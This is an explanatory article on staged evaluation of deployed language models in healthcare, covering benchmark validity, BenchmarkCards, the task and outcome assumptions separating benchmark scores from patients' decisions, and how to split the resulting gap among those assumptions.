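# Staged evaluation of deployed language models: from benchmarks through assumption tests to trials

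## What is staged evaluation, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Staged evaluation is a procedure for judging whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, will work for the people who use it. An evaluator starts from the model's test score, writes down the assumptions about users and results behind it, then checks those assumptions in turn and re-estimates performance after each check. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) proposes this general procedure, using a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues as its main example. In that trial, LLMs named the right medical condition for 95% of written patient descriptions, but people who consulted LLMs arrived at the right condition 34% of the time, no better than people who had no LLM.

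The 95% is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers run on a model without real users. In medicine, the items are often exam questions, and the score is the share of correct answers. Benchmarks cost little to run, and anyone can repeat them. Deployment is the use of the model by its intended users, including what they type and what they then decide to do. The difference between benchmark and deployment performance is the evaluation–deployment gap, here 61 percentage points. This gap doesn't simply measure how much worse the model became, because the 95% is based on the model's answers and the 34% on the users' answers.

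Two more terms come from clinical research. A proxy outcome, or surrogate, is a measure that stands in for the result people care about, usually because that result is slow or expensive to record. For example, an expert's rating of a chatbot's advice might stand in for the patient's recovery. The proxy can improve while the result stays the same. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers judged notes made with an LLM's help to be better, but got no better at deciding which patients to test. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns people or groups by chance to have the tool or go without it, then compares results. Because the assignment is random, the experimenters can attribute any difference too large to be luck to the tool.

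### Validity

Psychologists were arguing about test scores long before LLMs existed. They call a test valid when its score measures what people think it measures, and they distinguish several ways a test can be invalid.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the concept its designers had in mind. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses the models that US health systems use to select patients for extra care. Many of these models use a patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. In one such model, which Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black. The model may have predicted costs perfectly well, but costs were the wrong measure of need.

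Internal validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure rather than quirks of its items. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such quirks in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's body language. They trained simple statistical classifiers on surface features of the questions in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly counts of words and word pairs. These classifiers cannot reason about law or causation, but they predicted the right answers well above chance on several of the benchmarks. Some LLMs may be using the same cues, though the evidence for this was inconclusive.

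External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places and times. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, which found that 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Image searches in Hindi return very different pictures from searches in English, even for ordinary words such as "wedding" and "spice". A high ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on photographs taken in India.

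Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns ordinary use. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) give the example of a benchmark of questions about pictures, which its makers presented as relevant to helping blind people. Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot". When other researchers gathered questions from blind people, the photographs were often poor, the questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Models at the time struggled with these questions.

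Researchers disagree on how these kinds of validity fit together. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat internal validity as a precondition of construct validity and list external validity separately, whereas Raji and colleagues class construct validity as an external validity issue. For an evaluator, these classifications matter less than the trade-offs between the kinds of validity. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) points out that a study in a working classroom is realistic but loses students halfway through, while a laboratory study may give clean evidence that applies to very few settings. These trade-offs are one reason to run several studies in a sensible order rather than just one.

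### Intellectual ancestors

The central instruction of staged evaluation is to state assumptions and test them. Jacobs and Wallach gave the same instruction in a 2021 conference paper, which begins with the example of measuring a person's height. Anyone who measures height decides, knowingly or not, whether shoes and hair count and how to measure someone who uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach insist that such decisions be stated and tested before anyone relies on the measurements. They also treat validity as a matter of degree, which an evaluator can support with argument but never fully establish.

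Raji and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks, focusing on ImageNet and GLUE (a collection of English-language tasks), which researchers had come to treat as measures of general visual or linguistic ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world, and they argue that expanding the benchmarks is not the remedy. They recommend using benchmarks for concrete, narrow tasks and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, for anything broader.

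Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, asked whether a public agency should build or use a predictive tool at all. Courts use tools meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but developers often train them on records of re-arrest. Police miss some offenders and arrest some people who have not offended, so a tool can predict re-arrest accurately and still predict reoffending poorly. Coston and colleagues sketch questions for officials to work through before building or using a tool, and they criticise existing checklists for assuming that deployment will go ahead once the checklist is complete. Raman and colleagues take a similar approach with the BenchmarkCard, a document in which they ask a benchmark's designers to state its built-in assumptions.

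In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to generative AI and divided measurement into four levels. In a study of how often a system produces demeaning text, the background concept is everything people might mean by "demeaning". The systematised concept is one explicit version of it, such as a list of patterns that includes likening a social group to an animal or a disease. The instrument is whatever detects those patterns, and the measurements are the labels it assigns to individual outputs. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument, which makes it hard to know afterwards what they measured.

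In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to examine MedQA, a benchmark of questions from US medical licensing exams. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten notes in which the doctor's assessment and plan involved the same drug or diagnosis, then tested models on those cases too. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71% on the exam questions to 28% on the real cases, and Llama 3's from 54% to 48%, so the model with the better exam score did worse on real cases. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, it got 29% of the matching cases right, compared with 28% overall, so a correct exam answer did little to predict its performance on the matching patients.

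There are reasons not to rely too heavily on those numbers. Both models are now old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and the exam provides answer choices, which a patient's chart does not. The authors also acknowledge that a shared drug or diagnosis may be a poor way to match patients to questions.

### What the 2026 proposal adds

Raman and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that the gap comes from assumptions that benchmark designers leave unstated, but that better benchmarks can repair only some of these assumptions. Which ones they can repair depends on the data needed to test each assumption.

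A task assumption is an assumption that test prompts and conversations resemble those in deployment. Evaluators can check it by collecting some real exchanges and comparing them with the test. If doctors wrote the test prompts but patients will write the real ones, the designers can use patients' own messages instead. If the test allows only a single question, they can allow a longer exchange. These changes improve the benchmark and should shrink the gap between test and deployment.

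An outcome assumption is that the score tracks what matters after the conversation. The benchmark in the opening case treated the LLM's answer as the final decision, but in deployment a person decides, which the authors call decision mediation. Their plain-language account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis for a patient who dismisses the advice. The patient ends up no better off than if the model had been wrong. The conversation may not reveal this, so testing the assumption requires observing people in a behavioural study or an RCT.

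The stages follow from that division. Conversation data is cheaper to collect, so the evaluator tests task assumptions before paying for studies of behaviour and results. The authors compare the sequence to the phases of drug trials, which grow in size and complexity, and draw on that field's long experience with surrogates. They exempt coding because a tester can run a program in a closed environment much like the one where it will be used. Medicine has no such environment, because the patient is part of the system.

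Little in the list of task assumptions is new. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues had already named single-turn tests and the absence of prospective users among five common faults of benchmarks. The new part is sorting assumptions by the data needed to test them, so an evaluator who finds an assumption knows what data to collect. These categories match the older types of validity only loosely. Raman and colleagues informally pair task assumptions with internal and construct validity, and outcome assumptions with external validity. But they count the match between test prompts and what real users type as a task assumption, although a mismatch is clearly a failure of ecological validity, and therefore of external validity.

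Their claim that no benchmark can settle an outcome assumption is also partly true by definition. If a benchmark is a test without users, it can't record what users do. The rest of the claim, that the missing piece is large, could turn out to be false. They estimate from a single trial that it makes up about half of the gap in the opening case.

### The rival diagnosis

Benchmarks may just be badly made, and there is plenty of evidence for that. Some of it comes from Andrew Bean, who also led the trial behind the 34% figure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and barely half of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

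Medical benchmarks have similar problems. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, checked 56 of them against 46 criteria and found that 49 failed to address contamination, the leaking of test items into a model's training data, and that 31 lacked any clear data audit or expert review. Contamination would inflate scores. In *LiveMedBench*, Li and Li (2026) report that 84% of the 38 models they tested did worse on clinical cases that appeared after the model's training data ended, which is a sign of contamination. Memorised answers would produce that pattern, but newer cases may also require newer medical knowledge. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, that found wrong reference answers and some questions with no answer.

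A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is named for. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. BBQ, a social bias test scored by accuracy, ranked the models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new commercial model.

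This evidence could be a reason to improve benchmarks first, and Alaa and colleagues propose a way to do so. Hospitals would check public benchmarks against their own patient records, without sharing the records, and publish the results. Developers would then choose benchmarks endorsed by the health systems most relevant to where they plan to deploy. Alaa and colleagues accept that studies of clinical usefulness have a place, but such studies require a model inside a working health system, which most researchers cannot arrange.

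Poor benchmark construction explains little of the opening case, though. Three physicians wrote the questions and four more reviewed them, with 24 years of experience on average, and a wrong reference answer can lower a good model's score as easily as raise it. The two diagnoses also overlap more than the papers' titles suggest. A benchmark with unrealistic prompts is badly made by most people's standards, and Raman and colleagues agree that its designers should fix it. They even accept a proxy outcome where earlier research has tied it to the clinical result, which is close to what Alaa and colleagues want from hospital records. The remaining disagreement is about uses for which no such research exists. Hospital records, which show what doctors decided about their patients, don't show what a person at home does with a chatbot's advice, so a benchmark for that use can't be validated until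 someone runs the study.

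## What happens at each stage?

Raman and colleagues set out five steps for an evaluator who already has a benchmark score and a planned use for the model:

1. Compare the benchmark's BenchmarkCard with the planned deployment.
2. Collect data for the task assumptions.
3. Test the task assumptions, and improve the model or the data where performance drops.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions.
5. Test the most important outcome assumptions with a behavioural study or an RCT.

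Raman and colleagues listed four steps when they described the procedure again for a wider audience in August 2026, because they included the ranking of outcome assumptions in the testing step. Keeping the two separate is useful because ranking takes only reading and expert judgement, while testing may require a trial, and the evaluator may find after ranking that no trial is necessary.

### Sorting the assumptions

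Task and outcome assumptions also have formal definitions. Let $P_B$ be the distribution of prompt–response pairs in the benchmark, and $P_D$ the distribution in deployment. A task assumption is one that an evaluator can test by checking whether $P_B = P_D$. An outcome assumption involves data outside these pairs, such as what a patient did after closing the chat.

A statistical test of that hypothesis may miss a real difference if the evaluator has few conversations. Raman and colleagues add that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because it takes knowledge of the field to judge whether the test compared the right features. The test may also detect a real difference that is harmless. Patients' messages could be shorter than doctors' and full of spelling mistakes without making the model less accurate, which is why the evaluator also measures performance in step 3.

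The paper names four assumptions, two of each type.

| Assumption | Type | What must be true in deployment | Test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query distribution | Task | Users write messages like the test prompts | Collect queries from patients and from doctors, and compare them | A sample of real queries |
| Interaction type | Task | The model does as well in a conversation as on a single prompt | Run the model both ways and compare its performance | Multi-turn conversations |
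| Decision mediation | Outcome | The user's decision matches the model's answer | Compare users' decisions with the model's | A behavioural experiment in which users decide |
| Proxy outcome | Outcome | A better score goes with a better clinical result | Estimate how closely the proxy follows the true outcome | Published evidence on that relationship, or a new RCT |

Raman and colleagues admit that this two-way division simplifies a spectrum. Some assumptions need both conversation data and outcome data. Others may be untestable even with outcome data, or testable only over a long period.

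The experiment in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) falls between the two types. It used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Paid online workers answered each question after chatting with an LLM in whatever way they liked.

An evaluator might test the assumption that users end up with whatever answer the model would have given. A worker may submit a wrong answer because they left out part of the question, because the model made a mistake, or because they disagreed with a correct reply. The conversation is enough to identify an incomplete question or a mistaken reply, but only the submitted answer shows whether the worker accepted the reply. Chang and colleagues found that users worded questions more ambiguously than the benchmark did and sometimes noticed the model's errors. An evaluator who had only the conversations would count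 errors that users corrected as failures, and the submitted answers alone would not show whether to work on how people ask questions or how they respond to the model's replies.

This assumption needs both kinds of data, but it was fairly easy to test because the outcome was a click in the same session. A patient's recovery takes longer and is harder to record. How hard an outcome assumption is to test therefore depends a good deal on how soon the outcome appears, and the two labels don't reflect that.

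### Step 1: comparing the card with the deployment

The evaluator starts with the benchmark score, the BenchmarkCard and a description of who will use the model and for what. The benchmark's designers fill in their part of the card once, with facts about how they built the test, and they don't have to foresee every use. The practitioner then adds a column for one deployment, stating whether each assumption holds there.

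Raman and colleagues completed a six-row card for the benchmark in the opening case, where patients would use an LLM as a medical assistant.

The row on intended use defines the two situations that the other rows compare, and contains no assumption of its own. The benchmark measures how well an LLM identifies conditions and "dispositions", meaning the right level of care, from self-care to going to hospital. In the deployment, patients consult the LLM about their own health.

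The row on authorship is a task assumption. The designers list the seven physicians who wrote or reviewed the examples. The practitioner answers that the assumption fails because patients write their own queries. The physicians' experience guards against wrong reference answers, but it doesn't make the prompts sound like patients wrote them.

Another task assumption is that the information is complete: the designers assume every example contains enough to answer the question. This holds only partially in deployment, since patients may omit or misreport things. Calling it a task assumption is a little loose, because a conversation log doesn't include symptoms the patient never typed. The evaluator must learn the facts of the case some other way, for instance by giving participants a scripted illness.

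The next row concerns the number of turns. All the examples are single prompts, but patients and LLMs will exchange several messages, so this task assumption fails.

The last two rows are assumptions about outcomes, and both fail. One concerns decision mediation. The benchmark treats the model's output as the decision, but in deployment the user decides. The other concerns the outcome measure. The benchmark measures how often the LLM selects the correct diagnosis or treatment, but the real outcome also depends on whether users follow the advice.

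Step 1 produces a list of three task assumptions and two outcome assumptions to examine. It may also lead the evaluator to choose another benchmark. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the cards of several benchmarks, picking the one closest to the deployment, and using it to select a model. If none is close, the evaluator at least knows that the available scores are weak evidence, and can build a new test or rely more on the later steps.

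A practitioner who selects a model this way might pay a lot more for a small improvement, and the card can't remove that risk. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by an average of 25 percentage points when each model answered alone, but by less than 10 points when people used the models. Both models are now old, but a newer model's large lead on a benchmark without users could shrink in the same way.

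### How the card differs from other documents

AI researchers already have several standard forms, most of which describe something other than a benchmark, such as a model or a risk. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and results broken down by group, such as age, sex or skin type. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a report focused on one model's test results, giving the benchmark, scoring rule and prompting method behind each score. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes RiskCards, each of which describes one risk across many models.

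Datasheets are closer to BenchmarkCards. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) wrote questions for a dataset's creators about its purpose, contents, collection and upkeep. They wanted creators to reflect on their assumptions. They did not intend a datasheet to demonstrate construct validity, though it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of it. A datasheet for the medical benchmark would record that physicians wrote the questions. A BenchmarkCard also requires the practitioner to decide whether that matters for a patient at home, and the label "task" or "outcome" indicates what data would answer that question.

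The name BenchmarkCard predates the 2026 proposal. Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues (2024) used it in *BenchmarkCards* for a longer template with thirty fields, including data sources, scoring formulas, licences and known limitations. None of the fields covers who makes the final decision. They tested their version by having an LLM draft cards for 100 benchmarks, interviewing ten people who use benchmarks, and collecting comments from 25 benchmark authors. The users mostly liked the format, though many wanted example questions and answers, which were missing. Only ten of the 25 authors found their card correct or in need of only minor clarification, so the drafts needed checking. These opinions concern whether a card makes a benchmark easier to understand, and they don't show that reading one helps people predict deployment performance.

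There is even less evidence for the version used in staged evaluation, which Raman and colleagues say they have not validated. They filled in both of their published examples themselves, including the practitioner's column, after the studies had shown how the models performed outside the benchmark. It is not known whether a practitioner with only the card, before launch, would mark the same rows as failing.

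Benchmark designers would also have to fill in the cards. Raman and colleagues propose that conferences require a card with each new benchmark, and that sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, publish the cards alongside the data. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that researchers have not widely adopted earlier forms of this kind. They checked the public documentation of 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 fields, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because they had matching benchmark descriptions for only 211 of the 635, so it partly reflects gaps in their own collection. Reuel and colleagues prefer to fill in as much as possible automatically from published sources. Gebru and colleagues had rejected automation for datasheets, arguing that writing the answers is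 what makes creators think. The staged-evaluation card has only six questions, so it may be short enough for designers to complete by hand.

### Steps 2 and 3: collecting conversations and testing on them

In step 2, the evaluator starts from the task assumptions that are in doubt and collects a sample of realistic exchanges. For the medical assistant, the sample would contain messages that patients wrote themselves and multi-turn conversations. Raman and colleagues describe this data as diagnostic and say that a few samples from the deployment setting are enough, which is true only for large effects. If a model answers correctly in 80% of 50 conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the evaluator could easily miss a 10-point drop.

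Researchers can collect such conversations before launch. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, recruited 163 people with health questions of their own, such as the cause of daily headaches, and watched or surveyed them as they used experimental chatbots at Google. The researchers told participants not to treat anything they read as advice or act on it. That instruction protects people from an untested system, but it also means that such a study provides no evidence about what patients would do next.

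Raman and colleagues give no rule for turning back at step 2. An evaluator would have good reason to return to the card if the sample contained something the card did not cover, such as patients who upload photographs or switch between two languages. This would add a new task assumption and might justify choosing a different benchmark.

In step 3, the evaluator runs the model under the benchmark's conditions and then under more realistic ones, changing one condition at a time. In the opening case, this meant replacing doctors' queries with patients' queries, then replacing single prompts with conversations. These two changes account for about half the gap. This step produces a revised estimate of performance and the size of the drop from each change. If a drop is large, the evaluator improves the model, often by collecting more data aimed at the weakness, and tests again. Once the drops are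 small enough by the practitioner's own standard, the evaluator moves on to the outcome assumptions.

Conversations with real patients are hard to score because their messages don't come with correct answers. Chang and colleagues gave their participants benchmark questions to ask about, so they could score every conversation against a known answer. Many evaluators require an LLM to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the researchers found that scores obtained this way differed from the accuracy of people using the same LLM by an average of 21 points. When they let the LLM reply in ordinary text, as it would in a chat, and extracted its answer afterwards, the average difference fell to 10 points, though this test still involved no human users.

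Step 3 includes two kinds of repair that are easy to confuse: making the benchmark more realistic, which usually lowers the score but makes it more accurate, and improving the model, which raises performance. If the developer trains the model on the conversations from step 2, the evaluator needs new conversations for the retest. Otherwise a good result may only mean that the model has memorised the old ones.

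### Steps 4 and 5: from conversations to decisions and results

In step 4, the evaluator reviews the outcome assumptions from the card without running an experiment. With help from people who know the field, the evaluator judges how much performance would suffer if each assumption were false and checks whether earlier research has already tested it. If there is good evidence that a proxy tracks the clinical result, the evaluator can keep the proxy. An assumption goes to step 5 if its failure could do serious damage and no existing evidence settles whether it holds.

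The ranking depends on judgement because the evaluator has not yet measured any of these effects. If the experts rank an assumption too low, it goes untested, and only a trial measuring the final result is likely to reveal the mistake. For example, a behavioural study of whether patients follow advice would not show whether following it makes them healthier.

In step 5 the evaluator runs a behavioural study or an RCT on the assumptions that remain. In Raman and colleagues' example, a behavioural study would measure how often patients follow the medical assistant's recommendations about where to seek care. If patients nearly always follow them, the quality of the recommendations is a good enough measure of deployment performance to keep using. If they often don't, the evaluator must find another proxy that tracks the outcome, or score the patients' own decisions.

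When an outcome assumption fails, the evaluator may have to return to the measure, the model, or the way people use the model. The evaluator then re-estimates performance and, after a substantial change, tests again. Raman and colleagues write that once the remaining drop is low enough, evaluation and deployment performance should be about equal and practitioners "can safely deploy". The conclusion about safety doesn't follow, because a model that scores 40% both on a benchmark and in use has no gap but may still be dangerous. Once the gap is closed, the evaluator can trust the estimate. The practitioner still has to require that the estimate be high enough and that users do better with the tool than without it.

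### Changing the product so that the assumption holds

When an assumption fails, developers can sometimes make it true instead of correcting the evaluation. Raman and colleagues give the example of a reminder system that leads users to follow the LLM's recommendation. If the system works, the recommendation again predicts the user's decision, so it becomes more reasonable for the benchmark to treat the model's output as that decision.

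The chatbot that Sayres and colleagues built applies the same idea to the assumption that patients give complete information. Patients often don't know which details matter, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, called the Wayfinding AI, to ask for them. It put clarifying questions in the main column of the screen and its best answer so far in a second column. In the final study, 130 people used both the Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation.

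This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the assumption now holds. The researchers measured people's satisfaction, which is a proxy outcome, and did not test whether people reached the right conclusion about their symptoms. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the preference.

Reminders can also do harm, because they help only when the model's advice is good. Workers in the *ChatBench* experiment sometimes improved on a model by noticing its mistakes. A product that pushes users to follow the model would lose those corrections. The evaluator would see a smaller gap between the model's answers and the users' decisions, but patients whom the model had misdiagnosed would be worse off. A change like this therefore needs its own test, which should measure patients' outcomes and not just agreement with the model.

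### A shared record of trials and tested assumptions

Running all five steps from scratch for every product would be expensive, so Raman and colleagues propose two public databases to reduce the burden. One would list RCTs of LLMs in different fields, to help people design new trials. The other would group behavioural and real-world studies by the assumptions they tested, so that an evaluator at step 4 could look up, for instance, whether patients tend to follow a chatbot's advice about going to hospital. Both are based on public clinical trial registries, where researchers describe many of their studies and others can search for them.

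There is still little evidence from trials. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. *Large Language Models in Medical Diagnostics*, also a review, found 23 relevant trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2025, none of which had reported results. More trials will have finished since then, but an evaluator considering an unusual use would probably still find no trial of anything similar.

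The nearest existing resource is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a common format and a public repository for AI evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues used it in their survey. It can help an evaluator see how a model scored on a benchmark and under what settings, but it was not designed to record whether users followed the model's advice.

A database of assumptions would be harder to build, because a finding such as "users lower the model's accuracy" may not carry over from one model to another. Chang and colleagues found that people using GPT-4o for mathematics did significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Accuracy did not drop with the weaker Llama model, apparently because users had more errors to catch. An entry that left out the model, the subject or the kind of user would mislead the next evaluator. Even with those details, many entries would soon describe models that nobody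 uses any more, though findings about people's habits might last longer.

### The objection that the assumptions are obvious

Raman and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only writes down what practitioners already know. Doctors, for example, hardly need a form to know that patients describe symptoms differently from physicians and don't always take advice.

Part of their reply is that practitioners from many backgrounds now use the same LLM for very different tasks, so there is little reason to think they all bring the same unstated assumptions to a benchmark score. Another part is that a practitioner can know an assumption is false without knowing how much it matters. For example, they may realise that patients' wording differs from the benchmark's without knowing whether this does more harm than the move from a single prompt to a conversation.

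The argument about size is convincing, but it supports the measurements in steps 3 and 5 more than the card, which contains no sizes. The card helps in choosing between benchmarks only if its answers differ from one benchmark to another, and the two published cards are very similar. The other card covers medical licensing exams, which Hager and colleagues had compared with real hospital cases. Those exams also provide complete information in each example, use single prompts, and treat the LLM's output as the decision. If most medical benchmarks share those features, a practitioner who has read one card will learn little from the next.

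Raman and colleagues estimate that, in the opening case, moving to conversations hurt performance more than switching to patients' own wording did. A developer relying on common sense might well have spent the budget on collecting patients' messages and kept the single-prompt format.

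## How much of the gap does each assumption explain?

To estimate that conversations did more damage than patients' wording, Raman and colleagues split the 61-point gap into one share for each assumption. They write the split as

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

where $f$ is the model, $R_B(f)$ is its performance on the benchmark and $R_D(f)$ is its performance in deployment. The sum runs over the assumptions $a$ that separate the two, and $\Gamma_a$ (capital gamma) is the share of the gap that belongs to assumption $a$. An evaluator finds a share by relaxing the assumption, which means changing the test so that it no longer relies on it, and seeing how far performance falls.

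The sign of the gap depends on what $R$ measures. Raman and colleagues use a loss function they don't specify, and a loss is usually higher when a model does worse. If $R$ is the percentage of wrong answers, it rises from 5 to 66 in the opening case, and the gap is +61 points. If $R$ is accuracy, the gap is −61 points. They report accuracy but give the drops as positive numbers, so by their convention a positive $\Gamma_a$ means that deployment lowers accuracy.

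### The medical-assistant trial

Raman and colleagues chose the trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues because it is one of the few large RCTs in which people consulted LLMs about medical problems. They started from the benchmark and relaxed one assumption at a time.

| Whose answer, and to what | Accuracy | Drop in points | Assumption relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's, to a doctor-written prompt | 95% | – | None |
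| The model's, to a single patient-written prompt | 83% | 12 | Query distribution |
| The model's, in a conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 | Interaction type |
| The user's own, after the conversation | 34% | 30 | Outcome assumptions |

The two task assumptions together account for 31 points of the gap, and the outcome assumptions account for the other 30. This split is the basis for the claim that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

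These figures are for naming the medical condition. Participants also had to choose a course of action. The models chose correctly 56% of the time on their own, and users did so 44% of the time. That gap is only 12 points, mainly because the models' own accuracy was so low. Raman and colleagues don't split it by assumption. The behavioural study they suggest is about where to seek care, but the 30 points that seem to justify the study come from naming conditions. Nobody has calculated the outcome share for choosing where to seek care.

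On both measures, users with an LLM did no better than participants without one. The formula leaves out this comparison. It measures how far users fall short of the model working alone, but a hospital or developer also needs to know how much better users do with the model than without it.

The gap between a model's accuracy alone and its users' accuracy can differ a lot from the gain people get by using the model. In the *ChatBench* experiment, Chang and colleagues also had people answer questions with no help. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o alone got 85% right when it could reply in ordinary text, people using it got 70%, and people on their own got 41%. The gap was 15 points and the gain was 29. On elementary mathematics with the weaker Llama model, the figures were 88%, 86% and 81%. The gap was 2 points, and the 5-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

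### Why the order changes the shares

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing the assumptions in another order could change the individual shares. They report only one order, so the 80% in this example is invented. Suppose doctors had held full conversations with the model and it had named the right condition 80% of the time. Interaction type would then account for 15 points, the fall from 95% to 80%. Replacing the doctors with patients would lower accuracy from 80% to 64%, so query distribution would account for 16 points.

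| Order | Query distribution | Interaction type | Task total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query distribution first (reported) | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Interaction type first (invented) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Average of the two orders | 14 | 17 | 31 |

In this example, patients' wording alone lowers the score by 12 points and conversation alone lowers it by 15. Together they lower it by 31, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 4 points arise only when both changes are present, perhaps because a vague patient also gives vague answers to the model's follow-up questions. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time attributes those 4 points to whichever assumption the evaluator relaxes last. Averaging over the two possible orders attributes 2 points to each.

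With the invented figure, the ranking also reverses when the order changes. Conversation accounts for more of the loss than wording in the reported order, but slightly less in the other order. With two assumptions, the ranking reverses whenever the extra loss from the combination is more than half the difference between the reported shares. Here the difference is 7 points, so an extra loss of 4 points is enough. If the shares had been 2 and 29 points, the extra loss would have had to exceed 13.5 points.

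Raman and colleagues therefore call the whole decomposition approximate, but the shares add up exactly to the full gap as long as the evaluator sticks to one order. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) shows why with an example from banking. A bank's forecast of its credit losses changes from one year to the next because its loans, the economic scenario and the forecasting model have all changed. Analysts replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast after each change. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate figures cancel and the steps always add up to the full difference. The total is wrong only if the evaluator combines shares from different orders, as in 12 + 15 = 27.

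No order is correct in general. Christiansen (2023), in *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions*, notes that theory gives no reason to prefer one, and that a popular solution is to average over all of them:

$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\pi} \Gamma_a^{\pi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of assumptions, $\pi$ is one of the $k!$ possible orders, and $\Gamma_a^{\pi}$ is the share of assumption $a$ in that order. The average $\phi_a$ is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among the players. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to divide a change in a model's performance among changes in its data. A change in the data that never affects performance gets a share of zero, as an evaluator would want for patients' harmless spelling mistakes.

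Calculating the average requires more tests. Mei and Lin state that $k$ assumptions need results for $2^k$ combinations. If the evaluator treats decision mediation as the only outcome assumption, the trial has three assumptions and therefore eight combinations. Raman and colleagues report results for only four of the eight.

A researcher must also be able to run and interpret each missing combination. Doctors could play patients and converse with the model. Participants could read the model's answer to a doctor's prompt and then decide for themselves. If participants instead read a doctor's whole conversation with the model before deciding, the result would be harder to interpret, since few people consult a chatbot that way. Mei and Lin recommend combining inputs that can't sensibly vary separately, or arranging them in justified groups. Combining them makes the result easier to defend, but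 the evaluator no longer learns which of the combined assumptions caused the gap.

### The task total depends on the order too

Swapping the two task assumptions doesn't change their combined contribution, because both orders start at 95% and end at 64%. Their combined contribution can change if an outcome assumption comes before either of them, so Raman and colleagues' statement that it stays the same whatever the order doesn't always hold.

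Suppose that participants had read the model's answers to the doctors' prompts, and that 70% of them (also an invented figure) had then named the right condition. The outcome assumptions would account for the 25-point fall from 95% to 70%. Moving to patient-written messages and conversations would then lower accuracy from 70% to 34%, so the task assumptions would account for the other 36 points, and the split would be 25 and 36 instead of 30 and 31.

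The split could also move the other way. Users' accuracy after the conversation was 53% of the model's (34 divided by 64). If the same ratio held for doctor-written prompts, users who read the answers to those prompts would be right about 50% of the time. The outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 points and the task assumptions for 16, a split of almost three to one instead of an even one. There is no evidence that the ratio is constant, but it's a fairly natural guess.

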